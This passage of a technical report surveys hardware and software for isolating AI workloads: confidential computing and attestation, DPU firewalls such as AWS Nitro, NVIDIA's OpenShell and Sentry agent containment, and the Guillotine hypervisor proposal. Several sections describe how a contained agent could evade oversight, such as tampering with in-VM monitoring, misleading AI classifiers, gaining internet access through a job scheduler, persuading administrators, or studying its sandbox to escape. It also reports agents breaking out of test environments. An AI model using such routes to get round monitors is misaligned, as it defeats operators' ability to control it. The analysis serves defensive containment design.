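*TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes how a virtual machine sets up a secure connection to a device. The virtual machine and the device first authenticate each other. The virtual machine then sets the device's security options and locks them, and they set up an encrypted path. From then on, the device must report any attempt by the hypervisor or an attacker to change protected settings, including those for DMA and memory mapping. Without the lock, the hypervisor could wait until the hospital had checked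 the GPU and then change where the GPU sends its data.

Switches can forward this encrypted traffic without being able to read it, which would help on a PCIe fabric like Liqid's. But the packets have to cross the switch unmodified, and Microchip's fabric switches translate addresses. An operator would need to ask the vendor whether the encryption works with this address translation.

Mainstream software did not yet support TDISP when Yin and Wang wrote in May 2026. Their overhead measurements, and those of Asad and Grunseid, therefore include the extra step of passing data through buffers.

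### What the protection costs

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. The overall slowdown comes from moving data and commands, so it varies widely with the workload and the software.

| GPU | Work | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Serving a model on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% slower |
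| B200 | Serving a model on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% slower |
| B200 | Serving a model on one GPU, software as shipped | 35–39% slower |
| B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% slower |
| B300 | Serving at a capped request rate | 1.1% slower |
| B300 | Serving dense models, default settings | 13–14% slower |
| B300 | Serving mixture-of-experts models, default settings | 25–28% slower |
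| B300 | Restoring cached results from host memory | First word takes 131% longer |

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown in serving a model in confidential mode to the commands that start each small calculation on the GPU. Each command takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Their test program issued about 181 commands for each step of text generation, and each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them together, each step took 1.04 times as long.

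Yin and Wang found a similar problem with data transfers. In confidential mode, a single program's transfers from host to GPU slowed from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. The serving software vLLM overlaps small transfers with other work to save time, but in confidential mode the transfers queue behind each other. Turning the overlap off raised one model's output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 4,522 without confidential computing. Training is harder to speed up this way because its overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

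All four researchers work for companies that specialise in confidential computing and have an interest in showing that it is practical. Yin and Wang's B300 figures also come mostly from single runs. But the researchers in both studies trace the overhead to communication and report the large penalties of untuned software. A tenant should check the software's settings before expecting an overhead of a few per cent for serving.

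Storing a language model's cached results in pooled memory saves work only if the GPU can fetch them quickly. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, restoring such results raised the wait for the first word from 405 to 935 milliseconds in confidential mode. Turning off vLLM's overlap reduced it to 413 milliseconds. They restored the results from the server's own memory, so a CXL pool would add further delay.

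### Confidential tenants on a shared NVLink system

With Hopper, a tenant who needed several GPUs in confidential mode had to take every GPU connected to the server. On a B300 server with eight GPUs, the operator can give tenants partitions of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants at once, each with two GPUs and able to see only those two. In a two-GPU partition, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes a second, far faster than between host and GPU. NVIDIA encrypts this traffic, but multicast through the NVLink switches no longer works.

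Attestation does not yet cover everything that keeps these tenants apart. A tenant can verify its virtual machine and its GPUs, but not the fabric manager's software or the routing tables in the NVLink switches. Encryption should prevent a wrong route from revealing the tenant's data, but the tenant still has to trust the operator to set up the partition correctly.

NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims near-native performance for the rack. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang tested it.

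### Protected memory over CXL

CXL 3.1 introduced the TEE Security Protocol (TSP), CXL's counterpart to TDISP. Synopsys, a chip design company, explains that TSP covers memory accesses over CXL.cache and CXL.mem, while TDISP covers CXL.io. TSP lets a confidential virtual machine use memory on a CXL device without exposing the memory's contents to the hypervisor. SNIA (2025), a storage industry association, gives proprietary model parameters as an example of data such a device could hold.

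The host first authenticates the memory device, then configures it and locks the configuration. After that, every read or write carries a mark showing whether it is for a confidential virtual machine. The device keeps a matching mark for each 64-byte line of memory, so it can detect when an ordinary request tries to access a protected line. Test slides from Future Memory and Storage (2025), an industry conference, show that the host can turn on access control for reads before it locks the device.

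TSP supports pooled memory only on devices that connect directly to their hosts. The scope statement in the CXL Consortium's *Add support for HDM-DB targets with TSP* (2024) includes these devices even if they have several ports for several hosts. It excludes CXL switches, all devices behind them, and memory that several hosts share at the same time. This scope is consistent with both Das Sharma and Wagh, who limit TSP to directly attached memory devices, and *Space-Control*, which credits it with support for pooled memory.

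TSP could therefore protect a pool wired like Pond or Octopus, if the processors and memory devices supported it. It would stop a compromised hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's slices, which Pond's owner table alone does not do. The Pool Manager could still take a slice away, because TSP protects the data but does not guarantee that the tenant keeps the memory. TSP does not cover pools that divide one memory device into logical devices, because such a device needs a switch, as the consortium confirms in the *"Introducing the CXL 4.0 Specification" Webinar Q&A Recap*.

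CXL 4.0 did not change this. The only TSP change in the CXL Consortium's presentation is that the security controls for bundled ports now all go through one port. But the CXL Consortium's *Link IDE Switch Passthrough* (2026), an amendment sponsored by an NVIDIA engineer and last updated in March 2026, makes a narrow exception for switches. A switch that supports it forwards encrypted memory traffic between a host and a device without decrypting it.

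The amendment allows each host only one CXL device behind the switch, though PCIe devices can also be there. It excludes both port-based routing, which large CXL fabrics use, and devices divided into logical devices. The amendment therefore suits a single accelerator behind a switch, but TSP still does not cover a switched pool that divides its memory devices among hosts.

### Encrypting the link or encrypting at the host

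TSP leaves out most switches because of how CXL encrypts traffic. CXL's link encryption, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), protects data on each cable, but a switch decrypts the data on arrival and encrypts it again before sending it on. Tapping a cable yields only encrypted data, but anyone who controls the switch can read everything that passes through it. PCIe has a form of IDE that switches cannot decrypt, but CXL's memory traffic has no general equivalent. A switch might therefore be able to decrypt an accelerator's memory traffic but not its CXL.io traffic.

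Alternatively, the host can encrypt data before it leaves the processor. Warner compared this approach with a combination of link encryption and encryption inside the memory device.

| | Link and device encryption | Host encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Can a switch read the data? | Yes | No |
| Whom must the tenant trust? | The fabric manager, the switch vendor and the memory device | The host's processor and whoever controls its keys |
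| Who needs the keys? | Each memory device can have its own | All hosts that share the data need the same key |
| Can the memory device process the data? | Yes | No |
| Can the memory device compress the data? | Yes | Not well |

Host encryption protects a tenant from the operator only if the operator doesn't have the keys. In Warner's example, the operator configures the host's encryption, so the operator could presumably read the data. TDX avoids this by keeping the keys from the hypervisor. Encryption alone doesn't hide which addresses a host uses from a switch, or stop the switch from returning an old copy of the data. The host needs a separate integrity check to detect old copies.

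Sharing memory makes host encryption harder. If eight hosts share encrypted memory, all eight need the key, and an attacker who extracts it from one host can read the data of all eight. The CXL Consortium's TSP documents say that hosts may need to encrypt memory on a fabric to remove switches from the trusted computing base, but leave this to a future version.

### Physical attacks and forged attestation

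In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines. The attacker needs physical access to the server's memory and, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), control of the operating system kernel. The attack works because both companies' processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can learn from these repetitions.

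The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With these keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear protected. NVIDIA's GPU attestation is also affected because it relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine. In the hospital's case, the checks would succeed and the hospital would send its weights and patient records to a machine that the attacker could read.

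Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also tap the memory connection. They work only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers, according to SecurityWeek.

Intel (2025) responded that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD also published an advisory, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. Intel fixes ordinary flaws with updates, and attestation shows whether a machine has installed them. This doesn't help here, because the stolen keys came from machines that were already up to date.

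Another tenant, or an AI workload running on the server, cannot carry out these attacks through software alone. Confidential computing can still protect a workload from a remote attacker who takes over the hypervisor. It is much weaker against the operator's staff, who can open the server, although Asad and Grunseid list people with physical access among those it keeps out. A tenant with very sensitive data therefore has to consider who runs the datacentre and who can enter it. With pooled memory, the data also sits on memory devices outside the server, which gives people with physical access more places to look for it.

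### What a protected workload can still do

Confidential computing keeps others out of a workload but does not limit what the workload itself can access. The hospital's virtual machine can still contact any service that its network connection and passwords allow. If an AI agent inside it starts misusing a storage service, the encryption hides the agent's activity from the operator, just as it hides the patient records.

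Confidential computing also limits what the operator can inspect. The operator cannot use the hypervisor to read the virtual machine's memory and see what the agent is doing. In confidential mode, NVIDIA turns off detailed GPU profiling and restricts precise timers, because both could leak protected data. The operator keeps some control, since the hypervisor still manages the server's resources and can shut the virtual machine down.

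Attestation can also help to control an AI workload. A company could encrypt its model's weights and release the key only to machines running approved software, such as a version that logs every command the model requests. Someone who copied the encrypted weights could not use them without the key. TEE.fail undermines this arrangement, because an attacker with a stolen attestation key could pretend to be running the approved software.

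Even genuine attestation only identifies the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. It doesn't show whether that software has flaws or what the agent does later. If the approved software lets the agent send requests to the whole internet, the machine will still pass every check while the agent does so. Monitoring inside the virtual machine has to be part of the approved software, and the agent might try to tamper with it. An operator can enforce limits outside the agent's control on the network traffic that leaves the virtual machine.

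## Enforcing network limits from a separate processor: AWS Nitro and NVIDIA Sentry

The simplest way to limit a server's network traffic is for its own operating system to run a firewall, a set of rules about which addresses and services the server's programs may contact. But an attacker who takes over the operating system can delete those rules and any monitoring software that might raise an alarm. NVIDIA describes this as a general weakness of security software that runs on the host it protects.

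A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system, which lets the firewall run on the card instead of the host. The host passes its packets to the card over PCIe, and the card decides which ones to forward. An attacker with full control of the host can send the card any packet, but cannot change the card's rules from the host. To get past the rules, the attacker has to find a flaw in the card or take over the software that manages it.

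NVIDIA's *Switching Support* explains how this works on its BlueField DPUs. A small switch inside the card sits between the host and the network port. The card's own operating system has a matching virtual port for each network interface on the host. Software on the card connects these ports to the network and applies the operator's rules. It can also load the rules into the switch, which then handles packets in hardware.

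The arrangement works only in the mode where the card's processors, not the host, control the switch. The operator must also close any management route from the host to the card, because a host administrator who can reinstall the card's software can remove the rules.

### AWS Nitro

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses separate cards for this purpose. According to AWS (2024), its Nitro System underlies every server type that its EC2 computing service has launched since the start of 2018. The Nitro cards include one for the customer's private network, one for networked drives, one for local drives and a controller. A security chip protects the server's firmware from unauthorised changes. The hypervisor has little left to do except divide up the processor and memory.

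The cards matter most when a customer rents a bare-metal server, which has no AWS hypervisor. *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (All Things Distributed, 2020) explains that the customer gets direct access to the processor and memory and can even run another company's hypervisor. AWS therefore can't rely on any software on the main processor to contain the customer.

On a bare-metal server, AWS relies on the Nitro cards to enforce network limits. The consultancy Xebia reports that only Nitro components may connect to the AWS network, so the server has to send its traffic through them. The customer can replace the operating system without changing what the cards allow. AWS can also stop or reset the server without the customer's cooperation. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the Nitro controller does this through the security chip and a private connection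 to the server's baseboard management controller.

On servers that have a hypervisor, AWS gives the hypervisor no networking software, and it never initiates communication with other Nitro components. AWS would treat any attempt to do so as a sign of a flaw or a break-in, which makes a compromised hypervisor easier to spot. An AI agent is harder to monitor this way because it has legitimate reasons to contact many services.

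Most of this evidence comes from AWS. In slides from a security conference, AWS (2026) reports that the security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's architecture in 2023 and affirmed all its security claims. An architecture review can find design mistakes, but it doesn't show that every card implements the design correctly. Still, unlike CXL memory pools, Nitro has a long record of separating customers on a public cloud.

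Customers can still change their own firewall rules through AWS's management interface. An agent on a bare-metal server could do the same if it had the customer's credentials. It could request access to a new address, and the card would enforce the wider rules. A customer can prevent this by keeping credentials that can change the rules off the machine.

### Remote direct memory access

A firewall rule that lets one server contact another may also let it read or write the other's memory. AI clusters often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the first server's network card accesses the second server's memory without involving the second server's processor or operating system. The second server's network card therefore has to check the request.

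Suppose server A needs results from server B's memory:

1. A program on B registers a block of memory with B's network card. The card records the block's address and size and whether other machines may read or write it. The program receives a remote key, a 32-bit number that identifies this permission.
2. B sends the address and the key to A in an ordinary message.
3. A's card sends a read request containing both, over a connection that the two programs have already set up.
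4. B's card checks that the key is valid, that the request stays inside the block and that the block allows remote reading. It also checks that the connection and the block belong to the same protection domain, a group that B's software has defined. The card then fetches the data by DMA and returns it.

The remote key is not a cryptographic secret, and RDMA normally sends it unencrypted. Someone who saw or guessed a key would still need a connection in the right protection domain. But if a service puts all its clients in one domain, one client could use another's key to read or change that other client's data. The service can reduce this risk with a separate domain for each tenant, keys that expire after each transfer, and encryption.

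Network partitions determine whether A's request reaches B. On InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, each packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or a limited member. A subnet manager, InfiniBand's counterpart to a fabric manager, gives each card a list of its partitions, and the card rejects packets from any other partition.

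Limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other. An operator can make a storage server a full member and the tenants limited members, so that each tenant can reach the storage but not the other tenants. On Ethernet, operators use virtual networks and rules in switches or network cards for the same purpose.

These rules offer little protection if a tenant can change the card's settings. On a bare-metal server, the tenant controls the operating system, which traditionally configures the network cards. NVIDIA changes this in its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks with a design called BlueField Astra. The BlueField-4 DPU has a direct connection to each SuperNIC, the network card that carries traffic between GPUs in different racks. The operator sends rules to the DPU, which programs them into the SuperNICs. Tenants can move data through the SuperNICs but can't manage them.

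### One file request, check by check

Suppose a program on an AI server needs a file of customer records from networked storage. The server has a BlueField-4 running NVIDIA's storage and security software, and the storage system uses RDMA. The checks would run roughly as follows:

1. The host's operating system checks whether the program may open the file. It then sends the request to what it takes for a local storage device, which is really the DPU.
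2. DOCA Vault, which runs on the DPU, identifies the program, the file and the action, such as reading or writing. It blocks any combination that the operator's policy doesn't allow.
3. The DPU's firewall checks whether this server may connect to the storage system.
4. The network checks that the server and the storage system are in the same partition or virtual network.
5. The storage system checks the permissions of the account making the request.
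6. The storage system sends the data by RDMA. The receiving card checks the remote key and the address range.
7. The IOMMU checks the address when the card writes the data into the host's memory.

An attacker who has taken over the host's operating system can skip the first check and change the IOMMU's settings, but the other checks run elsewhere.

The second check is weaker than it looks, because Vault relies on another program, DOCA Argus, to identify which program is asking for the file. Argus reads the host's memory by DMA and finds the operating system's records of running programs. It can also compare a fingerprint of each program with an approved list. NVIDIA says both tools keep working if the host is compromised, but a hostile operating system controls the records that Argus reads and might be able to pass off one program as another. The attacker could then use the file permissions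 of any approved program on that host. A rule that denies the whole server access to a file doesn't have this weakness.

Argus probably also can't inspect a confidential virtual machine, because the machine's private memory is closed to DMA. Where Argus can read the host's memory, the DPU becomes part of the trusted computing base of everything it monitors. An attacker who took over the DPU could read that memory as well as the network traffic.

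Vault covers only files. Lockwood, a storage specialist who helped design a system for one of NVIDIA's partners, points out that Vault doesn't support S3, a widely used interface for object storage. The firewall and the storage system's own permissions would still apply to a request for the same records through S3, but Vault's check on the program would not.

### OpenShell and Sentry

In September 2026, NVIDIA combined its DPU with software designed to contain AI agents. NVIDIA (2026) presented this as a response to AI companies' reports that their agents had broken out of test environments. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) describes the design's three parts. The models run on Vera Rubin systems, the agents and their tools run on Vera CPUs under software called OpenShell, and a monitor called Sentry runs on BlueField-4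 DPUs.

OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files, programs and networks. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's rules can specify the program making a request and the request's destination, method and path, so an operator could let an agent read from a service but not write to it. OpenShell can also keep real passwords outside the sandbox, so that the agent can use a service without seeing them. If the agent starts other agents, OpenShell limits the permissions of each one.

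The sandbox depends on the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. NVIDIA explains that OpenShell refuses to run an agent with administrator rights and uses kernel features to block forbidden files and system calls. An agent that exploited a kernel flaw to take full control could turn off these restrictions. One remedy is to give each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Spectro Cloud, a software company, does this in a product based on NVIDIA's design, according to Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments*.

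Sentry is meant to keep working if the sandbox fails. It combines Argus with DOCA Tower, a proxy on the DPU that relays the agent's network traffic (NVIDIA, 2026). Tower decrypts the traffic, checks each request against the operator's rules and forwards the requests that comply. AI models can also classify the agent's messages and look for changes in its behaviour. Sentry stores its records on the DPU, where the agent can't edit them.

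The DPU sits on the agent machine's only path to the model, so blocking that path at the DPU is an effective way for the operator to stop an agent. The program on the machine then can't get new instructions from the model. Commands already running could continue, however, so the operator would also need to cut the machine's other connections.

A Nitro card can confine a customer without interpreting what the customer is doing. Sentry's job is harder because it has to interpret messages that a hostile agent may have written to mislead it. The software that does this could have flaws, and the AI models could misjudge the messages. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends using risk signals such as the models' judgments only to reduce an agent's permissions. Under that rule, an agent that fooled the models would avoid a new restriction but gain no new access.

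### The evidence for NVIDIA's claims

NVIDIA has tested OpenShell against hostile agents. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours, in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about their proposals and mistakenly approved one that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository.

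The result shows why a fixed check should follow an AI reviewer's decision. But the sessions totalled only nine hours, and the agents had one target. The proposal that got past the reviewer was malformed, so the result doesn't establish whether OpenShell would have stopped a well-formed one. NVIDIA ran the experiment itself and tested OpenShell, not Sentry.

No independent test of Sentry appears to be public. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, an article on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, describes it as an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted behaviour, and notes that this depends partly on how operators configure it.

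NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. A card could plausibly start dropping packets that quickly once misbehaviour is detected, but detecting it may take much longer. Even a few milliseconds can be long enough to leak data. NVIDIA says its DPUs can enforce policies at up to 800 gigabits a second, and a link at that speed carries 100 megabytes in one millisecond. An agent could send out a stolen password in far less time, so blocking a forbidden request before it leaves is much safer than reacting afterwards.

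Digital Trends reports that NVIDIA also told Reuters the platform could have prevented the 2026 breach of Hugging Face if OpenAI had used it during the evaluation where the breach began. Nobody has tested this vendor's claim by rerunning the event with the platform in place. The claim also depends on what rules OpenAI would have set, because neither OpenShell nor Sentry blocks a route that its policy allows.

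Sentry is part of a reference design and requires supported hardware (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, 2026), but operators can use OpenShell without that hardware. A company that says it uses OpenShell may therefore have no separate processor monitoring its agents.

### Traffic that bypasses the DPU

A DPU can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. WWT, a technology reseller, says that NVLink traffic between GPUs in a rack doesn't cross a DPU, and that InfiniBand traffic between racks goes through the SuperNICs instead of the BlueField-4 DPU. Argus still collects some information about the InfiniBand traffic, but doesn't inspect the traffic itself.

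CXL memory traffic probably also bypasses the DPU, because the processor's CXL link is separate from its connection to the DPU. A firewall on the DPU therefore can't stop a host from reading a slice of memory that the fabric manager has assigned to it by mistake.

| Traffic | Does it pass through the DPU? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| From a host to storage and other services over Ethernet | Yes | The DPU's firewall, Vault and Tower |
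| Between GPUs in different racks over Ethernet | No, through SuperNICs | Rules that the DPU programs into the SuperNICs |
| Between GPUs in different racks over InfiniBand | No, through SuperNICs | InfiniBand partitions and RDMA keys |
| Between GPUs in one rack over NVLink | No | NVLink partitions, IMEX and GPU drivers |
| Between a processor and pooled CXL memory | No, judging by the wiring | Switch bindings and the memory device's checks |
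| Between programs on one host | Usually not | The operating system, hypervisor or OpenShell |

The gaps matter less for the machine where an agent runs its tools. That machine needs Ethernet to reach the model, the internet and most services, and the DPU is well placed to control all of these connections. But the GPUs that run the model exchange most of their data over NVLink or through SuperNICs, so the operator has to rely on partitions there and can't expect Sentry to detect a forbidden transfer.

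### When the destination is allowed

An agent that can submit jobs to a scheduler may gain network access through it, just as it may gain pooled memory. The scheduler might start the job on a server with internet access that the agent's own machine lacks. The agent can then reach the internet through that server without breaking any rule on its own machine's DPU.

NVIDIA acknowledges that an allowed interface can move data, create computing resources or cause other effects outside the intended controls, and that the policy can be wrong. Tower can reduce this risk by allowing only certain requests, such as those that check on a job but don't start one. This helps only if whoever writes the rule knows what the scheduler does with each request.

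The operator can also put the second server behind its own DPU and give the job no more access than the agent that requested it has. The scheduler then has to send the agent's identity with the job. If it submits every job under its own identity, the second DPU can't distinguish the agent's job from one that a trusted employee requested.

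## A computer designed to contain an AI model: the Guillotine proposal

A DPU checks a server's network traffic on a processor that the server's own software cannot control. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer that would apply the same kind of check to every device an AI model uses, including its GPUs. The model and the hypervisor that supervises it would run on different processor cores with separate memory, and the model could reach a device only through the hypervisor. The three computer scientists, from Harvard and Princeton, presented the design at HotOS, an operating systems workshop that another speaker there, charlycst (2025), describes as a place for early-stage and controversial ideas.

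Events since then have strengthened the case for containing AI models with more than an ordinary virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine gives an agent with hacking skills too much to attack.

### The model as the attacker

The attacker in this design is a trained model that is already in use. Guillotine is meant to stop it from escaping, by accident or on purpose. Mickens and colleagues worry most about a model that studies its sandbox to find a way out and one that rewrites itself to become more capable.

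The trusted computing base includes the hypervisor's software, the special chips, the physical safeguards and the software that detects misbehaviour. The human administrators are only partly trusted, because a model might deceive or persuade some of them.

Confidential computing, unlike Guillotine, assumes that the hypervisor cannot be trusted. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a test environment for regulators, built on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, that treats the host's operating system and hypervisor as untrusted. Guillotine's hypervisor has to be able to read everything in the model's memory, so an operator could not simply run the model in a confidential virtual machine on top of it.

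### Two sets of cores

On an ordinary server, a virtual machine and the hypervisor take turns running on the same core. Both leave traces in the core's caches, stored address translations and branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next. The hardware stops the virtual machine from reading the hypervisor's memory directly, but these traces can still leak information through timing.

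Guillotine has model cores, which run only the model's software once the machine has started, and hypervisor cores, which run only the hypervisor. Each set has its own caches and main memory. No bus connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, so they cannot address it. Pond does have a physical path for forbidden requests and relies on its owner table to reject them.

The hypervisor cores can use private control buses to pause a model core, change its registers, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or cut its power. Another private bus lets them read and write the memory of paused model cores.

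The hypervisor can also lock the model cores' memory settings so that the model cannot create new executable memory or change existing programs. This is meant to prevent a model from adding code to itself. The lock would not stop an approved program from interpreting new scripts, because the processor treats a script as data. It also covers only the model cores, and most of a large model's computation runs on GPUs.

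### One request, from the model to a device

Suppose the model needs a document from a database on the network. The hypervisor has already given it a port, which is permission to use one particular network card. The port corresponds to an address in a small region of memory that both sets of cores can use. The request then goes as follows:

1. Software on a model core writes the details of the request into the shared region.
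2. It writes to the port's address, which sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core reads the request and decides whether to allow it.
4. If it does, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself.
5. It puts the reply in the shared region and interrupts the model core.

A request to a GPU takes the same route. The hardware limits how often model cores can interrupt a hypervisor core, so that a model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.

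If the hypervisor checked a request in the shared region and then read it again to carry it out, the model could change the request in between, and the hypervisor would perform an action it had never approved. The usual remedy is to copy the request into private memory first, then check and carry out only the copy. Mickens and colleagues do not go into this detail, but anyone writing the hypervisor would have to handle it.

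Requests to some devices are also much harder to check than requests to others. The hypervisor can compare a network address with a list, but a GPU request may contain a whole program, and the hypervisor cannot generally predict everything that program will do. The hypervisor would have to accept only known programs or rely on the GPU's own memory protection.

### Why the model cannot use devices directly

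Cloud providers often let virtual machines bypass the hypervisor for speed. With single-root I/O virtualization (SR-IOV), one physical device appears as several virtual devices, and each virtual machine exchanges data with its assigned virtual device by DMA. The IOMMU still limits which memory the device can access, but the hypervisor doesn't see what the virtual machine sends.

Guillotine forbids SR-IOV because its hypervisor must be able to record, change or block every exchange as it happens. The ban also stops the model from writing to a device's control registers, which removes one way to attack the device's firmware.

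But the devices still use DMA, and Mickens and colleagues do not specify what restricts it. The hypervisor cores operate the GPU, so the GPU has some connection to their side of the machine. If the GPU could write to the hypervisor's memory, a model that took control of the GPU could do so too, despite the missing bus. An IOMMU that only the hypervisor cores can configure would block this route, and its settings would then be part of the trusted computing base.

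### What it removes from ordinary virtualisation

Giving the model its own cores makes several features of ordinary processors unnecessary. A normal hypervisor keeps a second set of page tables to limit which physical memory each virtual machine can use. Guillotine does not need them to protect the hypervisor, because the model cores cannot reach the hypervisor's memory. Model cores also need no hypervisor mode, and they handle timers and errors without the hypervisor. The hypervisor doesn't have to schedule several virtual machines on one core.

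On a shared server, the second page tables also separate virtual machines from each other. A Guillotine machine running two tenants' models would still need some way to divide the model cores' memory between the tenants.

An earlier design, *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023), has a mechanism that could do this. It gives each tenant whole cores and a fixed range of memory. Registers on each core hold the permitted ranges and, once locked, cannot change until the management software resets the core, so even a tenant that fully controls its operating system cannot widen its own access. A prototype on a small RISC-V board ran several copies of Linux this way. A second prototype, on ordinary x86 processors, tested performance but did not enforce the isolation.

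This work makes part of Guillotine more believable because it shows that tenants can run on separate cores without a hypervisor beneath them. Zhou and colleagues note that Amazon and Microsoft already give most virtual machines whole cores and a fixed amount of memory. But tenants in the prototypes use devices directly through SR-IOV and an IOMMU, which Guillotine forbids, so the prototypes don't measure the overhead of checking every request. Zhou and colleagues also warn that some leakage between cores remains.

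Guillotine's hypervisor may also be more complex than its designers hope. They want a formal proof that its software is correct, like the one for the small operating system kernel seL4. But if the hypervisor core operates the GPU, it probably needs much of the GPU's driver. On a server that gives a virtual machine direct access to the GPU, the driver runs inside the virtual machine. Drivers for modern GPUs are large and change often, so moving one into the hypervisor could add more code to verify than the simpler handling of memory and scheduling removes.

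### Attestation and six levels of isolation

Before loading the model, the control console, a separate administrator machine, uses attestation to check that the destination is genuine Guillotine hardware running the right hypervisor. People also inspect the hardware regularly for tampering and new components, in case the model has persuaded a technician to add some.

The console can then place the model at one of six levels.

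| Level | What happens | How the operator reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal rules | Not applicable |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed records | Change the rules |
| Severed | The hypervisor closes every port but leaves the model cores on for inspection | Reopen the ports |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
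| Decapitation | The machine's cables suffer physical damage | Replace the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware | Impossible |

The last three levels work even if the hypervisor fails. For example, cutting the network cable stops the model's messages even if the model has taken over the software. The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals, and the machine goes offline if either side stops receiving them.

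The console has seven administrators. Five must agree to relax the isolation, but three can tighten it. A model would therefore have to win over five of them either to gain more freedom or to prevent the rest from restricting it. However, three mistaken or corrupted administrators could apparently order the destruction of a datacentre, so an operator might sensibly require more votes for the irreversible levels.

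### What exists so far

Mickens and colleagues report no prototype, simulation or measurement, and nobody appears to have built a Guillotine machine since. Their proposal requires special chips from the start, although *Governed MCP* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tools, describes Guillotine as running on ordinary hardware, with custom chips planned for later. An operator could reserve some cores of an ordinary server for a hypervisor today, but all the cores would still be connected to the same memory, so page tables would again have to separate them.

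Some of the proposal's benefits come from how the chip is wired. If a manufacturer built the chip correctly, no program on a model core could read the hypervisor's memory with an ordinary load instruction, however capable the model was. The hypervisor would also leave no traces in the model cores' private caches.

Other benefits depend on work that nobody has done. The hypervisor has to detect harmful requests and have no exploitable flaws. The devices must not provide a way around it, and the physical switches have to work when someone needs them. Mickens and colleagues expect such machines to make models more expensive to run, so regulators would also have to require companies to use them.

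Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* warns that checking every device request could create a serious bottleneck, and notes that the Guillotine proposal doesn't discuss performance. It also objects that a perfectly isolated model can still do harm through the channels it is allowed to use, for example by writing convincing emails. Edera sells hypervisors, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but it does see real value in a simpler hypervisor made for AI workloads.

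Schneier (2025) drew attention to the proposal in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*. One reader replied that nobody can yet secure computers even against human hackers, and that a model this dangerous should have no network connection at all. Complete disconnection would be simpler and safer, but Guillotine is for models that people want to use, which need some way to receive questions and send answers.

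### Guillotine in a pooled datacentre

The proposal describes cores "on a single machine", but the largest models run across many. A single NVL72 rack has 18 hosts. Guillotine hypervisors also refuse connections from each other, to stop models from cooperating to improve themselves. This rule would block the traffic that a model spread over 18 hosts needs to run. The operator would have to put the whole rack under one hypervisor, which would need private control connections to every host.

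Transfers between GPUs are the hardest to reconcile with the design. When one GPU reads another's memory over NVLink, it sends no request that a hypervisor core could check. Yin and Wang's measurements suggest that sending the data through host memory instead would cut the speed to about a ninth, and any checks would slow it further.

The hypervisor could instead approve the connection between two GPUs once and not check the transfers that follow, much as IMEX does. It would then control what entered and left the group of GPUs, and NVLink partitions would have to separate the group from its neighbours. This is more practical, but it breaks the rule that the hypervisor monitors every exchange.

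Software that resembles Guillotine's request path already exists for network traffic. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) describes two ways for GPUs to send data to other machines through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. The GPU can either control the network card directly or send its request to the host's processor, which operates the card. Programs can switch between the two methods without code changes.

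The route through the processor lets operators inspect requests on the host, but it adds delay, and high-performance systems with suitable hardware favour the direct route. *GPU-Initiated Communication* (2026) describes a prototype of the processor route that uses 16-byte requests and whose speed varies with the state of the host's processor. A hypervisor core could plausibly check such short requests. But the data itself can still travel straight between the GPU's memory and the network card in these systems, whereas Guillotine's hypervisor is supposed to be able to read and change it.

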